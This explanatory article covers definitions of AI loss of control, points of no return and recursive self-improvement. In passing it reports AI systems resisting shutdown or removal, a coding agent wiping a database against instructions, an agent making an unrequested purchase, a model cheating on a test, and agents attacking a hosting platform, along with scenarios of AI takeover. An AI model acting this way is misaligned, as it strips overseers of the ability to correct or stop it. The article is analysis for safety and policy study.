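# When humans could lose control of AI, and when humans and AI could become one

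## What do "loss of control" and "merging with AI" mean?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are computer programs that do work that would otherwise require human thought. For the most part, people still direct these systems, correct them and switch them off. Writers on the future of AI describe two ways this could end. One is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside human control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. The other is merger, in which humans and AI become so closely integrated that they function as one entity. Accounts of both tend to describe a threshold that humanity crosses, possibly without noticing at the time. Whether such a threshold exists, and whether anyone could reverse the crossing, depends a good deal on what the two terms mean, which the people who use them have not agreed on.

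Both ideas are old. In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler, then a sheep farmer in New Zealand, published a letter called "Darwin among the Machines" in a Christchurch newspaper. He argued that machines were developing much as species do, that people were becoming the servants who tended them, and that machines would one day hold supremacy over the world. Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, said in a 1951 lecture that people should expect thinking machines to take control at some stage. He cited Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), although *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) points out that the machines in the novel never take control. The forerunner of the idea of merging is "Man-Computer Symbiosis", a 1960 paper by the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider. His model was the fig tree, which cannot reproduce without the wasp that pollinates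 it, and the wasp, which cannot eat without the tree. He expected people to set the goals and computers to do the routine work, in a partnership that would think as no human brain ever had. Licklider stopped short of full merger, since the tree and the wasp remain separate organisms.

### Competing definitions of loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, defines loss of control as a situation in which general-purpose AI systems (those that handle many kinds of task) operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". Because the definition requires that nobody has control, an AI system that faithfully served one dictator against everybody else would be a grave problem but would not count as out of control.

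The 2025 edition had a different second condition, "no clear path to regaining control". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), who compare the main definitions in the *Loss of Control Playbook* of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, found that wording ambiguous. It might or might not cover a disaster that people could undo at enormous expense, which the 2026 wording does cover. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* bases its emergency response scheme on the difference between costly and impossible recovery. It adds that the impossible cases need not end in extinction, because people might survive indefinitely as a marginal presence in a world they no longer run.

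A third definition comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between leading Chinese and Western scientists. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), the signatories of the statement from the July 2025 meeting in Shanghai included the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao. The statement's definition, as Stix and colleagues quote it, also describes systems outside anyone's control, but it adds "posing catastrophic and existential risks" and does not mention recovering control.

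Read literally, the two definitions would classify some cases differently. Only the Safety Report's definition covers a self-copying program that does little harm but that nobody can remove from the internet. Only the Shanghai definition covers a system that endangers millions of people for a week before engineers cheaply shut it down. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports that the group's next statement, signed in London in 2026, concentrated on AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse and placed loss of control among the challenges still ahead.

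Some uses of "loss of control" are broader. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI refers to humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Read literally, that covers a model that cheats on a test its user wanted it to take honestly, which has already happened. Stix and colleagues argue that the drafters cannot have meant this, because the Code classes loss of control as a systemic risk, meaning one with a significant impact on the whole EU market. A report by Tsinghua CISS, a centre for security studies in Beijing, cites a 2025 white paper with a similarly broad definition. The white paper uses "behavioral loss of control" for cases where an AI agent (a system that takes actions by itself) strays from its set behaviour, with unpredictable physical results.

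The definitions also differ on who or what undermines control. In active loss of control, AI systems evade or disable the measures that people use to restrain them. In passive loss of control, people stop exercising control because they have come to rely on AI for their decisions. The Safety Report's chapter on loss of control deals with the active kind and leaves over-reliance mostly to a separate chapter on human autonomy. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes both kinds, as well as the slow growth of AI influence over the economy, culture and government. So an expert who calls loss of control implausible may mean only the active kind, and may not be judging gradual disempowerment, the loss of human influence through many small transfers of work and decisions to AI.

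*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) uses an engineering description of control, borrowed from safety-critical industries, that covers both kinds. A controller, which may be a person, an organisation or a program, watches a process through sensors and acts on it through actuators to keep it within fixed safety limits. Control has failed when the process leaves those limits. This can happen without any AI system rebelling or any component breaking, even when every part works exactly as its designers intended. Barrett and colleagues developed this description for a simple arrangement with one controller, and they leave open whether it extends to AI systems far more capable than people.

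### Apollo's three degrees

Stix and colleagues doubted that any single definition of loss of control would work, so they looked at how other writers describe it. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fit at least one of four official definitions. Only 12 of the 40 had enough detail to estimate the economic damage. They plotted those 12 by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), then drew two boundaries that divided loss of control into three degrees.

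Stix and colleagues use *deviation* to mean harm or inconvenience that people can contain easily. In one of their examples, a coding system wiped a company's entire production database after explicit instructions to change nothing. In another, OpenAI's agent Operator bought something when its user had only asked it to find the cheapest option. The upper boundary of deviation is about $1.4 billion of damage, an inflation-adjusted figure from a 2011 US government assessment of national risks. Stix and colleagues do not regard anything below that boundary as loss of control proper.

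*Bounded loss of control* means great damage that people can contain, though with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. In a scenario by the researchers Kalra and Boudreaux, an AI system locks administrators out of the systems that run critical infrastructure, and work at hospitals and ports nearly stops. Staff take the machines offline while the AI resists removal, and recovery takes a long time. Eight of the 12 scenarios fall into this category.

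*Strict loss of control* is total and permanent. The other four scenarios all end in human extinction, which leaves nobody to regain control. Stix and colleagues give a nuclear winter that causes a prolonged collapse of agriculture as an example of a catastrophe on this scale.

Stix and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries are rough, but their graph has a more serious problem. They could not put a separate dollar value on persistence, so they used the same estimate for both axes. The graph therefore cannot separate a violent but brief accident from a mild but irreversible change, which is what a second axis should do. Suppose a society hands over its decisions one at a time, suffers no measurable damage, and finds that it cannot take them back. By dollar value alone, that would be a Deviation, if it registered at all. Stix and colleagues left human disempowerment out of scope because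 it is so uncertain, though they grant that loss of control may be a "creeping problem" whose starting date nobody can fix. Their finding that concrete scenarios begin well above the lower boundary is also weaker evidence than it seems, since people who write scenarios seldom include small mishaps.

### Oversight is not the same as control

Oversight, in the narrow sense, means that people observe and judge what an AI system does. Control also requires the power to change or stop it. For example, a night watchman with camera screens but no keys has oversight without control, because he can see a burglary but cannot do anything about it.

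Much of the literature uses "oversight" to mean both monitoring an AI system and intervening in it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) models it this way. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) counts someone as a human overseer only if that person is prepared and in a position to do both, and interprets the EU AI Act's requirement that people "effectively" oversee high-risk systems in the same way. A clerk who has to approve every decision and clicks "yes" each time may well oversee less than a supervisor who approves nothing in advance but watches closely and can step in.

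*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) lists four conditions for effective oversight, taken from earlier work. An overseer needs enough knowledge to recognise a problem ("epistemic access"), the means to do something about it ("causal power"), self-control, and the motivation to do the job properly. Any of these can fail while the rest hold. People might keep a working off switch but lose the ability to tell when to press it, or they might recognise the problem but find that the switch no longer works. They might also have the knowledge and the switch but not want to press it.

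### Thresholds, tipping points and points of no return

Writers on AI often use these three terms interchangeably, but someone leaning back on a kitchen chair can pass all three at different moments. A threshold is a level of some quantity at which a stated consequence begins, whether or not anyone can reverse it. When the chair tilts slightly, its front legs leave the floor, and they come down again if the sitter leans forward. A tipping point is a threshold past which a process continues on its own. The chair reaches it when the sitter's weight passes behind the back legs and gravity, which had been pulling the chair upright, starts to pull it over.

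A point of no return is the moment after which a given group, with given means, can no longer prevent an outcome. Someone who swings back too fast in a chair can't stop the fall alone, even before the chair reaches its tipping point, the angle at which it balances, but a friend standing behind can still catch the chair after it passes that angle. Planners who ask when it becomes too late to act therefore have to specify who would be acting and with what tools.

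Scientists often illustrate these ideas with a ball in a valley, separated by a ridge from a second valley. The ball's position represents the state of a system, such as the share of a firm's decisions that people still make. After a small push, the ball rolls back. The top of the ridge is the tipping point, and a ball that gets just past it rolls down the far side by itself. A threshold can be any line drawn across the slope. The point of no return depends on whether someone on the far slope is ready to stop the ball.

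The picture also illustrates hysteresis, where undoing a change takes a larger reversal than the step that caused it. If the ball is left alone and the ground slowly tilts instead, the first valley gets shallower until it disappears, and the ball rolls into the second. Levelling the ground again does not bring the ball back, because the second valley still has walls. The ground has to tilt the other way until that valley disappears too.

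In the simplest mathematical model, the ball's position *x* changes at the rate *x* − *x*³ + *h*, where *h* is the tilt. On level ground (*h* = 0), the valleys are at *x* = −1 and *x* = 1, with the ridge at 0. The left valley vanishes when *h* rises above 2/(3√3), about 0.385, and the right valley vanishes only when *h* falls below −0.385. Starting from level ground, a tilt just over 0.385 therefore moves the ball from the left valley to the right, but moving it back takes a reversal of about 0.77, twice as much. For the firm, the tilt might be the price advantage of AI over staff. A firm that dismissed its staff when AI became slightly cheaper would probably not rehire them as soon as AI became slightly more expensive.

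The definitions of loss of control describe different situations in this picture. "Impossible" recovery means humanity has passed a point of no return. When recovery is "extremely costly", humanity is more like a ball in the second valley, which people could still get out with enough effort. The EU Code's definition, a failure to direct a model reliably, describes only a threshold that people may cross and return from within a day.

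None of the definitions requires a tipping point. The picture does not prove that one exists either, because whoever draws it chooses whether to include a ridge. A slow cause can still have a sudden effect. Barrett and colleagues describe an "accumulative" route in the literature, in which threats and vulnerabilities build up gradually and control is lost only after some trigger. In the picture, this route is the slowly tilting ground, on which the ball barely moves for a long time.

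### Two senses of "indistinguishable"

People who discuss merger sometimes predict that humans and AI will become indistinguishable. One meaning is that an AI system passes for a human in conversation, which the Turing test measures. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, reported in 2025 that judges comparing a person with the language model GPT-4.5 in five-minute text conversations took the model for the human 73% of the time when it had instructions to play a persona.

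The other meaning is that a human and an AI system become one entity. Whether they have merged depends on how they are connected and whether either could keep working without the other. Passing for human depends instead on resemblance, and partly on how perceptive the judge is. A chatbot that fooled every judge would still be a separate system in a data centre. A person whose thinking ran partly on a computer, the kind of union that futurists such as Ray Kurzweil expect, might still be easy to pick out in any conversation.

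Only the second meaning is relevant to merger, and it complicates the definitions of loss of control, which all assume that people and AI systems are separate. If a merger were complete, nobody would be outside the AI system to control it or lose control of it. If it were partial, the question of whether people are in control would still apply to whatever remained separate.

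## When does it become too late to act?

In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, criticised how people worried about AI were planning their careers. They estimated when AI systems might seize political control of the world, then looked for work that would produce results before that date. Kokotajlo argued that they should plan around the last day on which they could still reduce the risk, which might come years before any takeover.

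It might also become too late to act before the milestones that forecasters usually watch for, such as the world economy doubling in size within four years or the deployment of a superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that at least matches people in every kind of mental work). Kokotajlo credited the philosopher Toby Ord with the same idea about existential risk in general. Ord had mentioned climate change, where the effects lag so far behind their causes that the time to act can run out well before the disaster.

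Kokotajlo described three situations in which it is already too late, although no AI system is giving orders. In the first, a laboratory has built a superhuman AGI and is keeping it isolated, but nobody knows how to align it, meaning how to make it pursue the goals its makers intend. Rivals will soon build their own versions, and there isn't time to convince them of the danger. Once they deploy an unaligned AGI, the only defence will be another unaligned AGI. Conquest by AGI might still take several more years.

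The AI systems in the second situation are weaker and more specialised, but businesses throughout the economy use them. Their abilities improve much faster than the techniques for making them safe. They also earn so much money that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow them down or keep them out of powerful positions. People wish they had started a political movement earlier, when the opposition was weaker.

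In the third situation, AI needs little skill beyond persuasion. Persuasion tools have made public debate so tribal that nobody can get governments or AI projects to take the risk seriously, and the factions with the most money and data have the best tools. Kokotajlo added that the people worried about AI might fall out with one another or become worse at finding the truth.

Only the first situation involves an AI system that could overpower anybody. In the other two, people have mainly lost the ability to persuade each other, so a large enough change in public opinion might still rescue them.

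### Too late for whom, and with what?

A commenter on the online forum LessWrong objected to Kokotajlo's post. The commenter agreed that people have to prevent an outcome before it happens, but argued that a point of no return exists only relative to a class of interventions, not as a plain fact about the world. In the commenter's example, nobody can say when it becomes too late to stop a falling 1 kg ball without knowing what equipment is available.

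Suppose somebody has a net to catch the ball. The ball's momentum, its mass multiplied by its speed, grows as it falls, so the net should be rated by the momentum it can stop. The commenter rated it by the force it could withstand, but gravity pulls on the ball with the same force all the way down. Ignoring air resistance, a 1 kg ball speeds up by 9.8 metres per second every second, so after *t* seconds its momentum is 9.8*t* kg·m/s. A net that can stop 19.6 kg·m/s is too weak after 2 seconds, and one that can stop 49 kg·m/s is too weak after 5. A ball dropped from 200 metres lands after about 6.4 seconds, so it becomes too late to use the weaker net about 4.4 seconds before impact and the stronger net about 1.4 seconds before.

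So, as the commenter pointed out, nobody can work out the point of no return first and then use it to decide how strong a net to buy. Getting a stronger net during the fall can also move the point. Three seconds into the fall, someone with only the weaker net is too late, but if a neighbour then lends them the stronger one, they have two seconds left.

The commenter doubted that human influence over AI would disappear at any identifiable moment. In the commenter's view, humanity lost some of it when OpenAI launched, and some in 1960 when the mathematician Norbert Wiener did not drop everything to work on alignment. The commenter joked that humanity lost some more because Samuel Butler, who wrote the 1863 letter about machines, was not also the computing pioneer Charles Babbage. The joke illustrates a real difficulty, because a future historian could date a takeover but would have to decide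 which alternative histories to count as possible before dating the point of no return.

Kokotajlo replied that he agreed and had never thought otherwise. His post defined the point for the people trying to reduce AI risk, and he meant the loss to be relative to the influence they have now, so earlier losses don't count. The point comes when "what little influence we have left mostly dries up".

Measuring against the group's present influence deals with the complaint that most of the loss is already in the past, but it creates another problem. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the group's influence halves every year and that "mostly dries up" means falling to a tenth of its present level. The point is then about 3.3 years away, because halving 3.3 times leaves about a tenth. If the group repeats the calculation a year later, using its new, smaller influence as the baseline, the point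 is still about 3.3 years away. The group could lose practically all its influence this way without ever reaching the point. Measuring against one stated year would fix this, although somebody would still have to choose the year and the fraction.

So the commenter is right that there is no single date, and the title of Kokotajlo's post is misleading. The definition gives a natural deadline only if influence drops steeply at some moment. Kokotajlo allowed that influence might fade over several years, or might already be fading, but he didn't treat this as the normal case. His practical advice doesn't depend on whether the drop is sudden or gradual. A student who plans to spend six years on a doctorate before starting work on AI safety should ask whether that work will still be useful in six years. This question can have an answer even if humanity as a whole has no deadline, because it concerns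 one person with one set of skills.

### Russell's two transitions

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a standard AI textbook, describes two transitions (quoted by Gardels in *AI Has Already Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, *Noema* magazine, July 2026). At the "loss-of-control transition", AI systems become capable enough to achieve their objectives whether or not people share them, and people no longer have a say in what happens. The earlier transition is the point of no return for research on how to control AI. It comes when the time left before the loss-of-control transition falls below the time needed to solve the control problem.

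Russell considers the earlier transition much harder to perceive, and says most of the people he talks to believe it has already happened. Gardels goes further in his headline, which places AI in the later transition already. He attributes a similar view to Russell in the text, but the quote he gives from Russell is about what comes "before that loss-of-control transition happens". Russell also says that these transitions are not sharp.

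The earlier transition can be written as an inequality. Let *L* be the time until AI reaches the loss-of-control level, and *S* the time needed to solve the control problem, both counted from today and assuming that work continues at its present pace. The transition has happened when

*L* < *S*

The numbers in this table are invented, and each row changes one thing about the first.

| Situation | *L* (years) | *S* (years) | Solution in time? |
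|---|---|---|---|
| Present pace | 5 | 8 | No, 3 years late |
| Capability research pauses for 4 years, safety research continues | 9 | 8 | Yes, by 1 year |
| Safety research goes twice as fast | 5 | 4 | Yes, by 1 year |
| Capability research slows to two-thirds speed | 7.5 | 8 | No, 6 months late |
| Capability research slows to half speed | 10 | 8 | Yes, by 2 years |

A pause or faster safety research can therefore reverse Russell's earlier transition. A pause works only if safety research progresses during it, which is uncertain because some of that research may require studying more capable systems.

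Delay makes the reversal harder. After one more year at the present pace, *L* is 4 and *S* is 7, so the shortfall is still three years, but safety research now has to go 1.75 times as fast to finish in time, up from 1.6 times a year earlier. After four years, only one year is left for four years of work, so it has to go four times as fast.

If both kinds of research kept a steady pace, the difference between *L* and *S* would never change, so the transition can still happen only if one of them speeds up or slows down. A breakthrough in capabilities might shorten *L*, or people might neglect the control problem. If *L* is 5 years and *S* is 4, they are on course to solve it with a year to spare, but after two years in which nobody works on it, *L* is 3 and *S* is still 4. Russell thinks competition is causing this neglect. He says people at the AI companies admit that they don't know how to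 solve the control problem and are "not really even working on it", because they have to release the next model before their rivals do. That is too sweeping, since several of these companies employ safety researchers and publish their work. His conclusion could still be correct, though, because *L* also shrinks faster than *S* if safety research merely falls behind schedule.

The row for two-thirds speed matches a comparison Russell made in September 2026, after Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, had called for the industry to slow down. In NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, Russell likened this to approaching a cliff at 40 miles an hour instead of 60. In the invented example, slowing down that much leaves the solution six months late, but it would have been enough if *S* were slightly smaller. Russell prefers a barrier, and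 he thinks Amodei also calls for one in his essay. A company could release a system only after demonstrating that it has the necessary safety properties, as makers of aircraft and medicines already must. Nobody would need to know *L* or *S*, because the barrier would stay closed until the solution was ready.

However, a barrier at release does not contain a system that escapes before then. Christiano and Wiblin (2026) point out in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* that the OpenAI agents that attacked the AI hosting platform Hugging Face in July 2026 were still being tested. Paul Christiano, formerly head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, has a different reason for slowing down. He thinks developers should probably do so now, until they have built the security, governance and risk management to slow down more sharply when it matters most.

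Nobody knows either number precisely. Russell said in November 2026 that almost all the heads of the leading companies expected AGI between 2027 and 2030, according to Hindustan Times' *AI that learns from humans is picking up our survival instinct*. In February he had told Sinha, in *‘75 per cent chance Artificial General Intelligence will not succeed’*, that the current effort to build AGI had about a 75% chance of failing because of technical limitations. If it does fail, *L* could be decades. AGI and the loss-of-control level might also arrive at different times, so even a good forecast of one would not establish when the other will arrive.

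*L* also may not be a single number. Russell says in NDTV's *Can AI Destroy Humanity?* that people could lose control quickly or slowly. If they lose it slowly, *L* might be 5 years by one reasonable criterion and 12 by another. If *S* is 8 years, the earlier transition would have happened by the first criterion but not by the second.

There are no comparable forecasts for *S*, and the control problem may have no solution. If it has none, *S* is infinite and no temporary pause can help. Another commenter on Kokotajlo's post suggested that if nobody can align AI, the point of no return was 1837, when Babbage described his general-purpose mechanical computer. That date assumes that people cannot choose to leave a technology unbuilt, and if they can, a permanent barrier would still work.

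People can therefore reverse Russell's earlier transition. It becomes irreversible when nobody can or will change the pace of either kind of research, as in Kokotajlo's second situation, where money and politics prevent any slowdown.

### Hard and soft points of no return

Gabriel Alfour, who wants AI developers to pause, described two points of no return in a 2025 essay, *AI Timelines and Points of no return*. The hard point comes when AI systems are powerful and intelligent enough to prevent people from switching them off. At the soft point, people can still switch the systems off but do not want to, for example because the economy, the armed forces or their own romantic lives depend on them. Alfour believes that the soft point is about as irreversible as the hard one and will probably come first.

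A commenter noticed that the essay itself defines the soft point slightly differently, as the point when people can switch the systems off in theory but "there is not enough geopolitical will left to do so". The commenter objected that it is odd to call this a point of no return, because governments that refuse to act this year might act in three years.

Alfour blamed his own wording. He meant a state in which everything is so captive that no independent will to govern remains, not one in which nobody currently wants to regulate AI. This answers the objection, but it makes the soft point very hard to detect. A government that has lost the ability to oppose AI companies and one that has other priorities would both do nothing. Outsiders could tell them apart only after an event that ought to make any government act.

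According to Gardels, an unnamed company head told Russell that he expects governments to intervene only after a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. The executive regards that as the best case, because the alternative is a larger and perhaps irreversible catastrophe later. If he is right, political will can return, but only after terrible harm.

Alfour thinks the world has already passed some lesser points of no return. He thinks it was once conceivable, but no longer is, that even one G20 country would make a ban on superintelligence its priority, or that a Western country would lead a collective fight against the large technology companies. The same commenter found both still conceivable. China's leader might conclude that superintelligence has to be stopped and demand negotiations under threat of nuclear war. Voters might elect opponents of AI after mass unemployment, although a four-year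 electoral cycle could be too slow. Military officers might seize power with a promise to stop AI. The commenter admitted that all of these scenarios are unpleasant and that any could fail. They suggest that the will to act could return, but give little reason to think that acting would work.

Russell's example of an AI system that takes over the internet to avoid being switched off falls between the hard and soft points. Hindustan Times reports that he thinks people could regain control by shutting the internet down, but that this would cost tens of trillions of dollars and perhaps kill thousands or even millions of people as supply chains collapsed. People could still switch the system off, so it would not have passed the hard point. But they would be reluctant to do so because of the damage, which the system would be using to hold them to ransom, rather than because they wanted to keep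 it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts extremely costly recovery as loss of control, so by its definition they would already have lost control.

Another commenter on *AI Timelines and Points of no return* proposed instead that the point of no return comes when even the most powerful people can no longer detect a misaligned AI system, or do anything about one they have detected. The commenter applied this test to *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast that Kokotajlo co-wrote. In the ending where AI takes over, the point comes when people wrongly clear a misaligned system called Agent-4 of suspicion. If nobody had caught Agent-4, the point would have come earlier, with decisions such as devoting too little computing power to alignment checks. On this view, people can pass the point through an ordinary decision about how to allocate computing power, while they still have a working off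 switch and are willing to use it.

If the soft point comes first, as Alfour expects, whether it is final depends on whether AI systems can resist being switched off by the time people change their minds. Suppose governments are unwilling to switch AI off until a disaster persuades them ten years later. If AI systems take twelve years to become able to resist, governments still have two years to act. If the systems take only six, governments are four years too late.

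## Could AI progress start to feed itself?

How soon AI systems could resist a shutdown depends partly on whether people or AI systems do the research that improves them. Until recently, people did almost all of it. If AI systems take over, each improved system could help build the next one sooner, a process called recursive self-improvement. Forecasts based on the past pace of progress would then give dates that are too late. Recursive self-improvement is the best-known candidate for a threshold in AI capability.

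### Good's argument and the chain reaction

The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

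In a passage that Gizmodo quotes, Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He opened his paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. But his optimistic conclusion assumes docility, and his argument for an intelligence explosion gives no reason to expect the machine to be docile.

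Good's argument also doesn't prove that an intelligence explosion would follow, because each improvement could be smaller than the last. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10% better, which designs one that is 5% better, and the gain keeps halving. Every machine improves on its designer, but none is ever more than about 21% better than the first. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) makes the same criticism more generally, arguing that an explosion need not follow if ideas become harder to find or some other input runs short.

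Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who popularised the term "recursive self-improvement", compares the process to a nuclear chain reaction. AI Impacts explains in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* that the comparison is to the behaviour of a uranium pile, not the power of atomic bombs. The pile does very little as people add material until it reaches a critical mass, and then it reacts much faster than they can move. The reaction dies out if the multiplication factor, the average number of neutrons from each fission that cause another fission, is below 1, and grows if it is above 1.

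Enrico Fermi ran the first such pile, in Chicago in 1942, at a factor of 1.0006. At that factor the number of neutrons doubles in about 1,155 generations, compared with 35 at a factor of 1.02. According to *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Chicago would now have an exclusion zone if some unknown effect had raised the factor to 1.02 before anybody could drop in the emergency cadmium, which absorbs neutrons.

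Fermi could measure his factor while he built the pile, but nobody had a comparable number for AI. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky listed the "returns on cognitive reinvestment" as an open question. The term means how much extra intelligence a machine gets by using its intelligence to improve itself.

### When each doubling comes sooner than the last

Economists now express those returns as a number, *r*, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Software efficiency is the amount of AI work that a fixed stock of chips can do. To double efficiency once, total research must grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*), so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the one before it.

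If AI systems do all the research, however, a doubling of efficiency also doubles the workforce, because the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Dividing the extra work by the extra workers gives the time that each doubling takes compared with the last:

2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

With *r* = 0.8, each doubling needs 2.38 times as much research as the last, so a workforce twice the size takes 1.19 times as long to complete it. With *r* = 1.2, each doubling needs only 1.78 times as much research, so the doubled workforce takes 0.89 times as long. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months and that nobody adds any chips.

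| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 3.8 months | 2.1 months | 3.1 years |
| 1 | 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 12 months | 28.5 months | 12.3 years |

This makes *r* = 1 a tipping point. Progress slows down when *r* is below 1 unless somebody keeps adding chips or human researchers, and speeds up when *r* is above 1 even if nobody adds anything.

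The formula has an exact tipping point at *r* = 1, but it would be hard to notice in practice. At *r* = 1.01, a company would need about a hundred doublings of efficiency to double its pace, and it would hit physical limits long before that. The further *r* is above 1, the more the threshold resembles Fermi's. The acceleration can't last for ever. At *r* = 1.2, the formula gives infinitely many doublings in the first 55 months, which is impossible, so *r* has to fall below 1 at some point. In the picture of the ball and the two valleys, this is when the ball, having rolled down the far slope, comes to rest on the second valley's floor.

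When the acceleration starts depends on how much of the research AI systems do, as well as on *r*. The formula assumes that they already do all of it. While people still do most of the research, doubling the software's efficiency increases the total workforce by much less than a factor of two, so progress may not feed itself even if *r* is 2.

### How large is *r*?

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated *r* for computer vision, reinforcement learning (in which a system learns from rewards) and language models. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, all above 1, the threshold for explosive progress. But two of the three 90% intervals extend below 1, and the widest runs from 0.38 to 2.71.

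The data behind these figures are poor. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who had published in each field, which misses useful work in neighbouring fields. The data also come from years when companies were buying far more chips, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from the extra hardware, which would make the estimates of *r* too high. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, which would make them too low.

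Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought has done much of the work on what these returns imply. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) argues that an explosion through software alone is plausible. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) models how fast it would go and how far it could get before software reached its limits. Both papers rely heavily on the same estimates from 2024, so their agreement should not count as two pieces of evidence.

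*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) has 22 authors, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, senior figures from OpenAI and Anthropic, and Eth and Davidson. They averaged Ho and Whitfill's central estimates and started from a doubling time of 4.5 months. With those figures, each doubling takes 76% as long as the last, and AI progress becomes ten times faster within about a year and a half. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

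The formula above gives a less dramatic result, 82%, for the same average *r* of about 1.39, because it assumes that doubling the workforce doubles the pace of research. Chan and colleagues' figures imply that doubling the workforce multiplies the pace by 2.6. The 2.6 figure is generous, since researchers working at the same time often duplicate one another's efforts, a problem that Chan and colleagues themselves list. With the more cautious assumption, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months.

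So the choice of formula matters less than whether *r* stays constant. In the cautious version, *r* has to remain at 1.39 while efficiency rises almost 4,000-fold. Nobody has data on whether it would, and Chan and colleagues present their figure as conditional on *r* holding steady and no other bottleneck appearing.

### Chips, experiments and training time

The simple model also leaves out the need for experiments. AI researchers test ideas by training models, which takes a great many chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, and final training runs used 10%.

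Labour would become abundant. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day, and that a human researcher's daily work corresponds to about 500,000. If expert-level AI systems cost no more to run than today's systems, those chips could do the work of about 20 million researchers, though the estimate could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. However, these AI researchers would have to share a limited supply of chips to run their experiments.

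Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have historically also reduced the compute needed for experiments and training runs, so the queue should move faster as software improves. Whether this works depends on how large an experiment has to be. Suppose a company has enough compute for 100 tests a year, each 1% of the size of its largest training run. A new algorithm then produces the same results with half the compute. If tests at the old scale are still informative, the company can now run 200. But if a test has to achieve 1% of what the largest run does to be informative, and the largest run now achieves twice as much, each test must also achieve twice as much, so the company can still run only 100.

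Chan and colleagues conclude that limited data would rule out an explosion through software alone in the latter case, and that nobody knows which case applies. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu studied a related question, how well researchers can substitute for computing power, by looking at how companies responded when the relative prices of the two changed. Their results were inconclusive.

Progress might also speed up for a while and then stop. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, training involves two processes, and AI systems can improve only one. If each process accounts for half the cost, making one free only doubles overall efficiency. AI-run research seems most likely to produce such spurts where checking results takes few resources, as in making existing code run faster, and least likely where it takes many, as in designing a new kind of model.

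Waiting time also limits the speed of progress. A large training run can take three months or more. Toby Ord makes this delay central to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), where he calls the time for one trip round the feedback loop the generation time. If it has a minimum, only finitely many improvements can happen by any given date, so AI capability cannot shoot up to infinity as it does in the simplest equations. It can still grow extremely fast. If every generation took three months and doubled efficiency, efficiency would rise 16-fold a year.

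Ord finds it plausible that progress would first accelerate as machines took over from people, then settle at a much faster but steady rate, and finally level off. He warns that measurements over a limited period cannot confirm that an explosion is under way, because whether it continues depends on returns at levels nobody has reached.

### AI's share of AI research in 2026

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that public benchmarks measure what AI systems can do, but not how much those systems speed up AI development. AI companies hold the direct evidence and choose what to publish.

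Anthropic reports that the share of its approved code written by AI rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. It also publishes an R&D Automation Index. According to Chan and colleagues, AI systems did 1% of the company's research and development work in March 2026 and 26% in August, with people supervising only broadly. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, which is a reason for some caution.

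Even if we knew exactly what share of the work AI does, we couldn't calculate the speed-up from that share alone. If AI systems did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest one task after another at their old pace, projects would finish only 1.35 times as fast. At 90%, they would finish ten times as fast. Most of the gain comes when AI systems take over the last tasks that only people could do.

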